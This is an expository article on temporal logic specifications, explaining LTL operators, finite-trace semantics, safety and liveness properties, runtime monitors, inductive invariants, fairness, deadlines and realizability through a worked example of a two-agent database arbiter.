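# Temporal logic specifications for AI safety: invariants, bounded response and their probabilistic forms

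## What does a temporal logic specification say, and how is it read?

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements whose truth depends on time, such as "the two valves are never open together" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Philosophers developed the first ones in the 1950s for arguments about time, and in the 1970s computer scientists began using them to state what a program must do while it runs. *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, a lecture course by Geatti and Montanari (2023), describes temporal logic as now the usual way to write system properties in both artificial intelligence and formal verification, the field that examines all possible behaviours of a system instead of testing some. AI researchers use it to write goals for planning programs, as well as reward functions and safety conditions for reinforcement learning, in which a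 system learns from rewards.

A temporal logic specification is one or more temporal logic formulas written for a particular system. Its advantage over plain English is that each formula has exactly one meaning, so a computer can check whether a given run of the system satisfies it. But somebody must first break the requirement down into simple yes-or-no statements, which is hard to do for a rule like "take reasonable care".

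### States, propositions and traces

Take an arbiter, a small program that decides which of two software agents may write to a shared database. If both write at once they may corrupt it, so each agent has to ask for access, and the arbiter either grants it or lets the agent wait. Four basic statements are enough to describe what goes on:

- r1: agent 1 is requesting access
- r2: agent 2 is requesting access
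- g1: agent 1 holds a grant
- g2: agent 2 holds a grant

These are the atomic propositions. Each is true or false at every step and has no internal structure in the logic. The state at a given step is simply the set of propositions true at that step. The real arbiter holds much more in its memory, including a queue, some timers and network connections, but the specification can refer only to what the propositions describe. The same limit applies to people who watch a program from outside. As Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, the states these observers see usually contain only the values of certain variables of interest.

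A trace is the sequence of states that one run produces. Here is a run of six steps, numbered from 0:

{r1}, {r1, r2}, {g1}, {g2}, {r2}, {}

Agent 1 requests access at steps 0 and 1, and agent 2 requests it at step 1. The arbiter grants access to agent 1 at step 2 and to agent 2 at step 3. Agent 2 requests access again at step 4. A proposition missing from a set is false at that step, so agent 2 is no longer requesting access at step 2, even though it is not granted access until step 3. The empty set at step 5 is a valid state in which all four propositions are false.

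The steps in a trace are ordered, but the trace doesn't fix how long each one lasts. A step could last a microsecond or an hour, which matters when a requirement includes a deadline.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions using the ordinary logical connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and four temporal operators. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are X φ, F φ, G φ and φ U ψ, which means temporal operators can nest to any depth.

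A formula is true or false at a particular step of a particular trace. An atomic proposition is true at step i if it belongs to the set at step i. The temporal operators have these truth conditions on a trace that never ends:

| Formula | True at step i exactly when | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at step i + 1 | φ at the next step |
| F φ | φ is true at some step j ≥ i | φ now or at some later step |
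| G φ | φ is true at every step j ≥ i | φ now and always from now on |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j | φ until ψ, and ψ does come |

The list doesn't need F and G, because both can be defined using U. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds if its negation never does.

On the arbiter's trace, X g1 is true at step 1 because g1 is true at step 2. The formula r1 U g1 is true at step 0 because agent 1 requests at steps 0 and 1 and gets its grant at step 2. For agent 2, F g2 is true at step 1 because the grant comes at step 3, but r2 U g2 is false at step 1 because agent 2 has neither a request nor a grant at step 2. The formula r2 U g2 is therefore stricter than "agent 2 gets what it asked for", since it also requires agent 2 to keep asking until it gets the grant.

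Some details of the table are easy to misread. "Eventually" includes the present, so a grant in the same step as a request counts as a response. "Until" requires the second formula to come true at some point. The formula ¬g2 U r2 is therefore stronger than "agent 2 gets no grant before it asks for one", because it is also false on a trace where agent 2 never asks and never gets a grant.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, which is why many specifications start with G, which requires the rest of the formula to hold at every step. Without G, r2 → F g2 covers only a request that agent 2 makes at step 0. Agent 2 makes no request at that step of the six-step trace, so the formula is true regardless of what the arbiter does.

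The "linear" in LTL means that a formula is about one run at a time. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a property that LTL therefore cannot express: that it is always possible for a robot to reach a certain room. This property concerns the runs open to the robot at each moment, including ones it never takes. LTL can express that the robot does eventually reach the room.

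### Two requirements on the six-step trace

The arbiter's two most obvious duties are to keep the agents from writing at the same time and to answer requests. The first is written G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), which means that at every step, the agents do not both hold a grant. The second, for agent 2, is written G(r2 → F g2), which means that whenever agent 2 is requesting, it holds a grant at that step or a later one. To evaluate either formula, we check whether the part after the leading G holds at every step. We first assume that the run ends after step 5.

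| Step | State | ¬(g1 ∧ g2) | r2 → F g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {r1} | true | true, no request from agent 2 |
| 1 | {r1, r2} | true | true, grant at step 3 |
| 2 | {g1} | true | true, no request |
| 3 | {g2} | true | true, no request |
| 4 | {r2} | true | false, no grant at step 4 or 5 |
| 5 | {} | true | true, no request |

The first requirement holds at every step, so G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) is true of this run. The second fails at step 4, and one failure makes G(r2 → F g2) false. Steps without a request count as successes because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so an arbiter that never receives a request satisfies the second requirement.

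### A run that has ended and a run that goes on

The verdict of "false" depended on the run being over. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) sets out the rules for finite runs, called LTLf. The syntax is the same as that of LTL, but no operator may reach past the last step. φ U ψ therefore requires ψ to be true at or before the last step, and X φ is true only if there is a next step and φ is true there. G φ means that φ is true at every step from the current one to the last, and F φ means that φ is true at one or more of those steps.

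These small changes have some odd consequences. At step 5 of the arbiter's trace, X g2 and X ¬g2 are both false because there is no step 6; on an infinite trace, exactly one of them would be true. (Some versions of the logic therefore add a "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step whatever formula follows it.) On an infinite trace, G F g1 means that agent 1 gets grants infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires F g1 to be true at the last step, which can happen only if agent 1 holds a grant at that step. De Giacomo and Vardi show that G F g1 and F G g1 therefore both mean "agent 1 holds a grant at the last step". They also note that a formula like G(r2 → F g2), where an implication separates the two operators, keeps a sensible meaning.

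Suppose the arbiter is still running and the six steps are only what its log contains so far. If agent 2 gets a grant at step 6 and never asks again, G(r2 → F g2) will be true of the complete run. If no further grant ever comes, it will be false. Because both continuations are possible, the formula is undecided. Bauer and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule with three verdicts. The verdict is true if every continuation of the observed steps satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. They argue that using only true and false is misleading for a run in progress, since a tester needs to know whether a property is settled or whether a violation could still occur.

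The formula ¬g2 U r2 from above can receive all three verdicts. After step 0 it is inconclusive, because agent 2 has neither asked for nor received anything. At step 1 agent 2 asks, and the formula becomes true whatever happens afterwards. If step 0 had been {g2}, the formula would have been permanently false.

The three verdicts are less informative for the arbiter's two duties. G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) is inconclusive after six steps without a double grant, since one could come at step 6, but a single double grant would make it permanently false (this is what makes it a safety property in the technical sense). G(r2 → F g2) is inconclusive on every finite trace, because a later grant can always answer an open request and a new request can always go unanswered. In an earlier report on the same problem, *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) called a permanent "inconclusive"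 on such a common requirement "quite ugly" and split it into "presumably true" and "presumably false". On the arbiter's trace, their refined verdict would be presumably true after step 0, presumably false at steps 1 and 2 while agent 2 waits, presumably true again after the grant at step 3, and presumably false from step 4 on. This is useful to an operator, but it only shows whether a request is currently open, and it can change at any step.

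The same report notes that researchers agree on what LTL means for infinite traces but not for finite ones. A percentage of "satisfied" runs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator treated the end of the log. The open request at step 4 is a failure under LTLf in a test episode that stops after a fixed number of steps, but it is not yet a failure in a live service.

### Pnueli's proposal

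LTL is geared to runs without end because of the kind of program it was meant for. Before it, the most influential way of reasoning about programs was the one Tony Hoare published in 1969. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) describes its basic statement, {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true before program S starts, then Q is true when S completes. One of Hoare's examples is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The proof shows that, on completion, the quotient q and the remainder r satisfy x = r + y·q, with r smaller than y. If y = 0, the program loops forever, but the statement still holds because it only covers runs that complete.

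An arbiter is not supposed to halt, so it has no final output for Q to describe. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) complained that the classical approach completely ignored operating systems and similar programs, for which halting is abnormal. He proposed judging a program by the whole sequence of states it passes through, and argued that correctness comes down to two main ideas, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a condition holds at every step. His examples include two processes never being in their critical sections (the stretches of code that use a shared resource) at the same time. Eventuality means that one situation always leads to another sooner or later, as when an operating system grants every request. One of the arbiter's two formulas expresses invariance and the other expresses eventuality.

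He adapted his notation from philosophical logic, using a fragment of an existing "tense logic" with only F and G. Later versions added X and U. He knew that an explicit clock variable could express any dependence on time, and some of his contemporaries had used one, but he objected that such a powerful device hides which features of time a simple property needs. He therefore sorted requirements by how many moments they have to mention. Invariance needs one and eventuality needs two, while he thought a first-come-first-served rule (if A asked before B, then B must not get the resource before A does) needed four. He covered only requirements that need one or two moments, and did not address whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

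The idea caught on quickly, and three years later Leslie Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, credited Pnueli with elegantly unifying the earlier proof methods. Apt and Olderog treat Hoare's logic and temporal logic as complementary. In their account, Hoare's logic follows the text of a program and suits questions about its results, while temporal logic can express properties that Hoare's logic cannot, such as a process entering its critical section infinitely often.

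### Formula, model and labelling rule

The claim that a system "satisfies its specification" depends on three separate things, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

G(r2 → F g2) is true of an arbiter that gives agent 2 a permanent grant from step 0, whether or not agent 2 requests it. If the arbiter also satisfies G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), agent 1 never gets a grant. Both formulas hold, though whoever wrote them presumably did not intend to exclude agent 1.

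Checking a log requires no model of the system, but a claim that also covers runs nobody has observed does. Pnueli used a very general kind of model, consisting of a set of possible states, an initial state, and a relation that gives the possible successors of each state. Because a state can have several successors, the model has many runs, and it satisfies a formula if every run does. If the designer of the arbiter models the network as perfectly reliable, a proof that agent 2 always gets its grant can be flawless, but a lost message may still leave agent 2 waiting forever in operation.

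Webster and co-workers checked a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system against the Rules of the Air. They formalised three short passages from some 15,000 words of regulation. One passage requires two aircraft that approach head-on, with danger of collision, to turn right. Sogokon and colleagues consider the result useful only if the formulas match the intended meaning of the English text and the model is faithful to the real aircraft.

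The head-on rule also shows the third dependency, on a labelling rule that determines when each atomic proposition is true. To use "danger of collision" as a proposition, somebody has to decide at what distance and closing speed it becomes true. Rizaldi's group, which formalised German rules for overtaking, had to do the same for the word "endangered", and called the process concretisation. For a system with finitely many states, Pnueli imagined a table listing the value of each proposition in each state. The formula is evaluated on the labels, so it cannot correct errors in them.

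The definition of g1 can by itself change whether the formula is true. Suppose the arbiter sends agent 1 its grant at step 2 and agent 2 its grant at step 3, but the database is slow and still accepts writes from agent 1 during step 3. If g1 is true only at the step when the arbiter sends the grant, the run yields the six-step trace above, and G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) is true of it. If g1 is true for as long as the database would accept a write from agent 1, the state at step 3 becomes {g1, g2} and the formula is false. The arbiter did the same thing in both cases, and both agents could write at step 3.

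## How is "this must never happen" written?

The arbiter's ban on double grants, G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), is an invariant, the simplest kind of temporal formula. In an invariant, everything after the G is a condition on a single state. We can check for violations one state at a time, in any order, because a state with both grants is a violation wherever it occurs. Computer Things, a software newsletter, gives everyday examples, such as an account balance that is never below zero.

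### Prohibitions that depend on the past

Suppose agent 2 must not get a grant before it has asked for one. At step 3 of the six-step trace the state is {g2}, which the rule allows because agent 2 asked at step 1. At step 0 the same state would violate the rule. No condition on a single state can distinguish the two cases, so no invariant over the four propositions expresses the rule.

The formula ¬g2 U r2 doesn't fit either, since it also requires agent 2 to ask at some point. The usual remedy is a weaker operator, W, which logicians call "weak until" or "unless":

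φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

This means φ stays true until ψ holds, or forever if ψ never holds. The rule for agent 2 is ¬g2 W r2. It holds if agent 2 makes a request before getting a grant, or if it never makes a request and never gets a grant. The request and grant can also occur in the same step, because the formula rules out grants only at steps before the request. Requirements that put one event before another are called precedence properties.

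The formula is weaker than it may sound, because a single request at step 1 satisfies it permanently. The arbiter may then grant agent 2 access any number of times without another request. Geatti and Montanari write "each grant is preceded by a request" as G(g → O r), where O means "at this step or an earlier one". For agent 2, that formula is equivalent to ¬g2 W r2, so it has the same weakness. If every grant needs its own request, the specification must also include G(g2 → X(¬g2 W r2)), which applies the rule again after each grant. This assumes that a grant lasts one step. If agent 2 keeps its grant for two steps, the second step counts as a new grant and needs its own request.

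Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of an online guide to Lamport's specification language TLA+, gives a subtler example in which two servers take turns going offline, so at least one is online at every step. The invariant "some server is online" holds. The requirement that the same server stay online throughout fails once each server has gone offline, although no state looks wrong by itself.

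### Bad prefixes

A double grant and a premature grant each happen at a definite step, and nothing the arbiter does later can undo them. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the name "safety property" for a statement that something will not happen, and "liveness property" for a statement that something must happen. These descriptions were informal. According to *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024), Lamport made the description of safety rigorous in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985.

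The definition of safety rests on the idea of a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can repair. Every infinite trace that starts with it violates the property. P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a bad prefix. In symbols, with σ[0..i] for the part of the trace σ up to step i:

for every infinite trace σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[0..i]·β ∉ P for every infinite continuation β

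The bad prefixes of G ¬(g1 ∧ g2) are the finite traces that contain a double grant. The bad prefixes of ¬g2 W r2 are the finite traces in which agent 2 gets a grant without having asked at that step or earlier, such as the two-step trace {r1}, {g2}.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) requires only that the "bad thing" happen at an identifiable point. It need not be harmful. The term "safety property" therefore excludes some requirements that are about safety in the ordinary sense. For example, the requirement that a fire door eventually unlocks is about people's safety, but it is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the door could still unlock.

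A safety property can also sound like a promise that something good will happen. Practical Alloy's *Safety, liveness, and fairness*, a chapter on the specification language Alloy, discusses a file-sharing app in which restoring a file straight after deleting it must bring back the earlier state. This is a safety property because any failure is visible as soon as the user has restored the file.

The syntax of a formula is often enough to show that it expresses a safety property. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* proves that a formula does so if "not" applies only to atomic propositions and the only temporal operators are W and X. G is also allowed, because G φ is the same as φ W false. The formula ¬g2 W r2 meets these conditions. A formula that doesn't meet them may still express a safety property, because the same property can be written in a needlessly complicated way.

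### Splitting a property in two

A liveness property, in Alpern and Schneider's definition, is one that every finite trace can still go on to satisfy, so it has no bad prefixes at all. F r2 is an example, since agent 2 can always ask later. Many properties fall into neither class. ¬g2 U r2 can fail because a grant comes too early, which shows in a bad prefix, or because the request never comes, which no finite trace can establish. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of such a mixture and separate its two parts. For agent 2 the result is:

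¬g2 U r2 = (¬g2 W r2) ∧ F r2

If we treat a property as the set of traces that satisfy it, every property is provably the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

They prove this with topology, but the argument also works in elementary terms. For any property P, let S be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for P. S is a safety property that contains P. Let L consist of the traces in P together with all traces outside S. Any trace in both S and L must be in P, so the intersection is exactly P.

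We still need to show that L is a liveness property, which means that every finite trace has a continuation in L. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, it is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L.

The same paper shows that any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that the system has more than one possible state, so the split into safety and liveness is not unique. The split is useful mainly because the two parts call for different proofs. A safety proof only has to show that every step of the program preserves some condition, while a liveness proof also needs a quantity that keeps shrinking until the promised event occurs. Programmers had found this from experience, and *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) proved it for the large class of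 properties that deterministic automata can specify.

### A monitor for "no grant before a request"

A monitor is a small automaton that reads a trace step by step and reports a violation. The monitor for ¬g2 W r2 needs three states and starts in "waiting". Each row of the table gives the monitor's next state for every kind of step.

| Monitor state | Step with r2 | Step with g2 but not r2 | Step with neither |
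|---|---|---|---|
| waiting: agent 2 has neither asked nor received a grant | asked | violated | waiting |
| asked: agent 2 asked before any grant or in the same step | asked | asked | asked |
| violated: a grant came first | violated | violated | violated |

On the six-step trace, the monitor stays in "waiting" at step 0, where only agent 1 asks. It moves to "asked" at step 1 and stays there. On the bad prefix {r1}, {g2}, it stays in "waiting" for one step and then moves to "violated". For an unfinished run, the verdict is inconclusive in "waiting", true in "asked" and false in "violated".

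The monitor only has to record whether agent 2 has asked, so it doesn't need to store the trace. Mutual exclusion needs no memory. Alpern and Schneider's automaton for it has a single state, with a loop that is available only while the two processes are not both in their critical sections. It has no "violated" state and rejects a trace when no transition fits. A monitor for the rule that every grant needs its own request has the same three states as above, but each permitted grant returns it to "waiting".

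Some safety properties, such as "agent 2 has never received more grants than it has made requests", have no finite monitor. Every violation of this property has a bad prefix, but a monitor would have to count unused requests, and that count can grow without limit. LTL cannot express this property. Geatti and Montanari explain in their course that every safety property LTL can express has a finite monitor.

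### Turning a safety property into an invariant

The monitor runs beside the arbiter and reads each state as the arbiter produces it. Each state of the combined system pairs the arbiter's state with the monitor's state, which records the relevant fact about the past. A new proposition v is true when the monitor is in "violated". The arbiter satisfies ¬g2 W r2 exactly when the combined system satisfies G ¬v, which is an invariant. The same construction works for any safety property with a finite monitor, and it leaves the arbiter's behaviour unchanged because the monitor only reads.

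Lamport had already claimed in 1977 that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. His retrospective illustrates this with Hoare's statement {P} S {Q}. An added variable, "pre", records at the start whether P is true and never changes afterwards. The statement then becomes the invariant "if pre is true and the program has terminated, Q is true". For the two servers, a record of which ones have ever been offline is enough.

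With this reduction, a tool for invariants can also check the other safety properties by searching the reachable states for one in which v is true. Adding monitors makes the system to be searched larger. A three-state monitor can triple the number of combined states, and each further monitor can multiply it again.

### True invariants that are not inductive

We can also prove an invariant without following runs, by showing that the condition is true in the initial state and that every step from a state where it is true leads to a state where it is still true. The condition then always holds. A condition that passes both tests is called an inductive invariant. A true invariant may fail the second test, because that test covers every state that satisfies the condition, including states the program can never reach.

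A simplified arbiter has an internal flag, "free". At the start, free is true and no agent holds a grant. The arbiter can make a grant only when free is true, and doing so sets free to false. When an agent releases its grant, free becomes true again. Two agents never hold grants at the same time, so ¬(g1 ∧ g2) is a true invariant.

However, it is not inductive. A state in which g1 and free are both true satisfies ¬(g1 ∧ g2), but the arbiter's next step could be a grant to agent 2, which would produce a double grant. The arbiter can never reach that state, but ¬(g1 ∧ g2) doesn't exclude it. The proof needs the stronger condition that exactly one of free, g1 and g2 is true. This holds at the start. A grant makes free false and either g1 or g2 true, and a release reverses that change. The stronger condition is therefore inductive, and it rules out a double grant.

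Lamport's example in 1977 was a buffer that holds at most b messages. One process puts messages in, another takes them out, and each uses two counters to decide whether it may act. He wanted to prove that the number of messages is always between 0 and b. That bound alone is not inductive, because it allows a state in which the buffer is full while the counters indicate room for another message. His proof therefore uses assertions that relate the number of messages to the counters.

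This difficulty remains with monitors. If the arbiter serves agents from a queue, ¬v allows a state in which agent 2 is in the queue while the monitor is still in "waiting", and the next grant could then be a violation. The proof has to add the condition that agent 2 is in the queue only if the monitor is in "asked". Finding such conditions requires understanding the design. Lamport argues that nobody understands why an algorithm is correct without knowing its inductive invariant, since what a program does next depends only on its current state.

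### The arbiter that grants nothing

An arbiter that ignores every request keeps g1 and g2 false forever, so it satisfies G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), ¬g2 W r2 and the stricter rule about fresh requests. The proof is trivial because "nobody holds a grant" is already inductive. Adding more rules that only restrict when grants are allowed would not exclude this arbiter, because it never grants anything.

Lamport makes the same point about mutual exclusion in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a TLA+ tutorial. An algorithm trivially satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever enters its critical section.

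Specifications of mutual exclusion therefore usually include a positive requirement. Van Glabbeek (2021), in *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs*, pairs "at most one process in its critical section" with starvation-freedom, which means that every process that intends to enter is eventually allowed to. The arbiter that grants nothing violates starvation-freedom at the first request. Starvation-freedom alone is also insufficient, because an arbiter that gives both agents permanent grants would satisfy it.

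## How is "every request is granted" written, and what does a deadline change?

Starvation-freedom is a response property, which means every trigger must eventually lead to its response. The formula is G(r2 → F g2) for agent 2 and G(r1 → F g1) for agent 1. Even combined with the ban on double grants, these formulas allow some very poor service.

### What "eventually" leaves open

The formula doesn't limit how long a request can wait. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) gives the example of a controller for an office building's front door, which must keep the door locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and must eventually open it if a fire breaks out. A controller that responds to a fire at midnight by opening the door in the morning satisfies these requirements.

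The verdict on this formula is also inconclusive for every finite trace. In *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification*, Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2020) designed an algorithm that learns a program by asking whether particular finite runs are acceptable. For "every request should eventually be granted", the correct answer is yes for every finite run, however long the last request has been open, so the algorithm would learn nothing. They therefore limited it to safety properties.

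A single grant can also answer any number of requests. In the six-step trace, agent 1 asks at steps 0 and 1 and gets one grant at step 2, which satisfies the formula for both requests. That is right if the second r1 is the same request still waiting, but wrong if agent 1 has two separate writes to make. One remedy is to require each agent to keep its request signal true until it gets a grant and then make it false for at least one step, so that each unbroken stretch of r1 stands for one request from agent 1. Without such a rule, matching grants to requests one for one requires counting the unanswered requests, which LTL cannot do when their number is unbounded.

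### Fairness assumptions

Whether an arbiter satisfies G(r2 → F g2) often depends on choices that its model leaves open. Suppose the model of the simplified arbiter, which can make a grant only when its flag "free" is true, doesn't specify which agent it picks when both are asking. One run of this model alternates forever between a state where the database is free and both agents are asking, and a state where agent 1 holds a grant and agent 2 is still asking. Agent 2 never gets a grant in this run, so the model doesn't satisfy the formula, although most people would expect a real arbiter to pick agent 2 at some point.

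A fairness assumption excludes runs like this one. It requires that if the system has the chance to take a certain action often enough, it does take it. Let e2 be a new proposition that is true when the arbiter could grant agent 2 access, because the database is free and agent 2 is asking. There are two common versions of the assumption:

- Weak fairness, F G e2 → G F g2: if the arbiter could make the grant at every step from some point on, agent 2 holds a grant infinitely often.
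- Strong fairness, G F e2 → G F g2: if the arbiter could make the grant infinitely often, agent 2 holds a grant infinitely often.

Weak fairness excludes a run in which the database stays free, agent 2 keeps asking and the arbiter does nothing forever. It allows the alternating run, because e2 becomes false every time agent 1 holds a grant, which makes F G e2 false. Strong fairness excludes both runs.

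Strong fairness alone doesn't guarantee a grant. If agent 1 crashes while it holds the database, e2 is false from then on. If agent 2 stops requesting after one step, the arbiter may never get a chance to serve it. The proof therefore also needs to assume that agent 1 always releases its grant, G(g1 → F ¬g1), and that agent 2 keeps requesting until it gets access. An unanswered request would then make e2 true infinitely often, so strong fairness would guarantee a grant.

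We have proved an implication, with the assumptions on the left and G(r2 → F g2) on the right. It is true of every run in which an assumption fails, so it still holds if agent 1 crashes and agent 2 waits forever. The assumptions about releasing the database and continuing to ask depend on the agents, but fair choice depends on the arbiter, so its programmer has to implement it, for example by letting the agents take turns.

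### Adding a deadline

A bounded response property gives the response a time limit: G(r2 → F≤k g2). The new operator is an abbreviation, which we can expand with X. For k = 2:

F≤2 g2 = g2 ∨ X g2 ∨ X X g2

The whole formula is then G(r2 → (g2 ∨ X g2 ∨ X X g2)). A bound of 2 covers three states because the step of the request counts. On the six-step trace, agent 1's request at step 0 is granted at step 2, which meets this deadline but would miss a deadline of k = 1. Agent 2's first request, at step 1, is granted at step 3, the last step allowed. Its second request, at step 4, needs a grant by step 6.

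If there is no grant at step 6, nothing later can repair the run. A bad prefix is a finite trace in which some request and the k steps after it contain no grant, and every trace that violates the formula starts with one. Bounded response is therefore a safety property, while response without a deadline is a liveness property. Computer Things illustrates the difference with a vehicle that may exceed the speed limit for a while. The requirement that it eventually slow down is a liveness property. The requirement that it not stay above the limit for "too long" is a safety property, which the vehicle can violate even if it slows down afterwards.

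The formula G(r2 → F≤2 g2) forces the arbiter to act, unlike the safety properties in the previous section. An arbiter that grants nothing violates it two steps after agent 2's first request. The deadline also makes the plain response formula redundant, because any grant within two steps satisfies the requirement that a grant eventually occurs.

Fairness assumptions don't help prove a deadline. In the simplified arbiter, every finite beginning of a run can be extended to a fair run. So if agent 2 can wait 100 steps in an unfair run, some fair run begins the same way and contains the same wait. To prove a deadline, we have to replace "agent 1 eventually releases its grant" with "agent 1 releases its grant within m steps", and the fair choice with a definite rule for whose turn it is.

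### A monitor that counts down

The monitor for G(r2 → F≤2 g2) tracks how many steps remain to grant the oldest open request. "Idle" means no request is open.

| Monitor state | Step with g2 | Step with r2 but not g2 | Step with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | 2 steps left | idle |
| 2 steps left | idle | 1 step left | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | idle | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

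On the six-step trace, the monitor stays idle at step 0, then moves to "2 steps left" at step 1 and "1 step left" at step 2. It returns to idle at step 3, when agent 2 gets its grant. The request at step 4 starts a new countdown, which reaches "1 step left" at step 5. Step 6 will either return the monitor to idle or move it to "violated".

For any k, the monitor needs k + 2 states: "idle", k countdown states and "violated". With k = 0, only "idle" and "violated" remain, because every request needs a grant in the same step.

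The monitor can track only the oldest open request, because newer requests have later deadlines and a grant that answers the oldest also answers them. If each request needed its own grant, the monitor would have to track which of the last k steps contain an open request. There can be up to 2^k combinations, so k = 10 gives 1,024 states besides the failure state, compared with 11 for the formula above.

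### Steps and seconds

A deadline in steps sets a fixed time limit only if all steps last equally long. If the arbiter records its state once a second, k = 10 means about ten seconds. If it records a state only when something changes, ten steps might take a millisecond or two days.

Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, expresses time limits in clock time. Each state in the trace has a time stamp, and each temporal operator can have an interval. With time in seconds, G(r2 → F[0,10] g2) means that every request by agent 2 is granted within ten seconds. The interval can also start later than 0. Gruhn and Laue, in *Specification Patterns for Time-Related Properties*, distinguish two meanings of "not before k time units". Either an early response does not count and another must follow, or an early response is itself a violation. F[2,10] g2 expresses the first meaning. The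 second also needs a ban on grants during the first two seconds.

Gruhn and Laue check such requirements with monitors that have clocks. If the response has a deadline, they only have to show that the monitor can never report a violation, but if it has no deadline, they have to search for infinite runs that violate the requirement.

Clock time complicates the claim that bounded response is a safety property. Suppose agent 2 makes a request at time 0 and the next steps occur at 5, 7.5, 8.75 seconds and so on, with each gap half as long as the last. The run has infinitely many steps, but the clock never reaches ten seconds. If no grant ever comes, the run violates G(r2 → F[0,10] g2), but every finite prefix could still be continued with a grant in time, so there is no bad prefix. Thomas Henzinger's *Sooner is Safer than Later* (1992) addresses this by defining safety relative to a condition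 such as the progress of time. If we consider only runs in which the clock eventually passes every limit, every missed deadline again produces a bad prefix.

When metric temporal logic allows exact times and time is continuous, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether any trace satisfies it. In 1996 Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Henzinger published a restricted version for which an algorithm can decide this, because every interval must be longer than a single instant. The restricted logic can express "between nine and ten seconds later" but has no operator for "exactly ten seconds later".

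The restriction helps less with generating a controller from a formula. According to Heim and Dimitrova, no algorithm can decide for every formula of either logic whether a suitable controller exists. The problem becomes decidable if we fix in advance the controller's clocks and the tests it may run on them.

Heim and Dimitrova avoid these problems by using discrete steps, so someone has to choose how long a step lasts. With one-second steps, a request that arrives just after step 0 first appears in the trace at step 1, and k = 10 allows a grant at step 11, so the agent may have waited almost eleven seconds. Setting k = 9 keeps the real wait below ten seconds but rejects some runs that met the deadline. One-millisecond steps make the error negligible but raise k to about 10,000.

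### Deadlines and mutual exclusion

A short deadline can be impossible to meet when the arbiter may make only one grant at a time. Suppose n clients share the database, each grant lasts one step, and every request must get a grant within k steps. If all n clients ask at step 0, the arbiter has to serve all of them during steps 0 to k. That gives it k + 1 steps, with at most one grant in each, so k + 1 must be at least n:

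k ≥ n − 1

An arbiter can achieve this bound by granting access to the clients in turn: client 1 at step 0, client 2 at step 1 and so on, starting again with client 1 at step n. Any n consecutive steps include one grant for each client, so no client waits more than n − 1 steps. Its grants don't depend on the requests. If the specification also bans grants without a request, the arbiter can serve the client that has waited longest. At most n − 1 others are ahead of any client, and each takes one step, so the bound still holds.

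With two agents, the arbiter can therefore meet a deadline of k = 1 but not k = 0. For k = 0, the requirements are G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), G(r1 → g1) and G(r2 → g2). The arbiter can't guarantee all three because it doesn't control the requests, and if both agents ask at step 0, it has to break one. Many traces still satisfy all three, including any on which the agents never ask at the same time and each holds a grant exactly when it asks.

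A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications*, describe this as a game. The environment controls some of the propositions, here r1 and r2, and the controller controls the others, here g1 and g2. At each step the environment chooses first. A strategy f is a function that takes the requests so far, R0, …, Ri, and returns the grants at step i. The specification φ is realizable if there is an f such that, for every infinite sequence of requests R0, R1, R2, …, the trace

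R0 ∪ f(R0), R1 ∪ f(R0, R1), R2 ∪ f(R0, R1, R2), …

satisfies φ. Computing such a strategy is called synthesis. The strategy can depend only on requests that have already arrived. Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, illustrate this with two similar formulas in which the environment controls p and the system controls q. The formula q ∧ G(p ↔ X q) is realizable, because the system can start with q true and then copy each value of p one step later. The formula q ∧ G(X p ↔ q) is not, because q would have to predict the next value of p.

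Requirements that look reasonable one by one can be unrealizable together even without a deadline. Cimatti and colleagues give a priority rule for clients that ask at the same time. For the two agents, with agent 1 first, it is

G((r1 ∧ r2) → (¬g2 U≤k g1))

where U≤k is "until" with the extra condition that g1 comes within k steps. Suppose both agents ask at every step. A grant to agent 2 alone would come before agent 1's grant and break the priority rule, while a grant to both would break mutual exclusion. Agent 2 can therefore never get a grant, and G(r2 → F g2) fails. An assumption about agent 1 can remove the conflict. If agent 1 never asks at two steps in a row, the arbiter can answer it at once and serve agent 2 at the next step at the latest.

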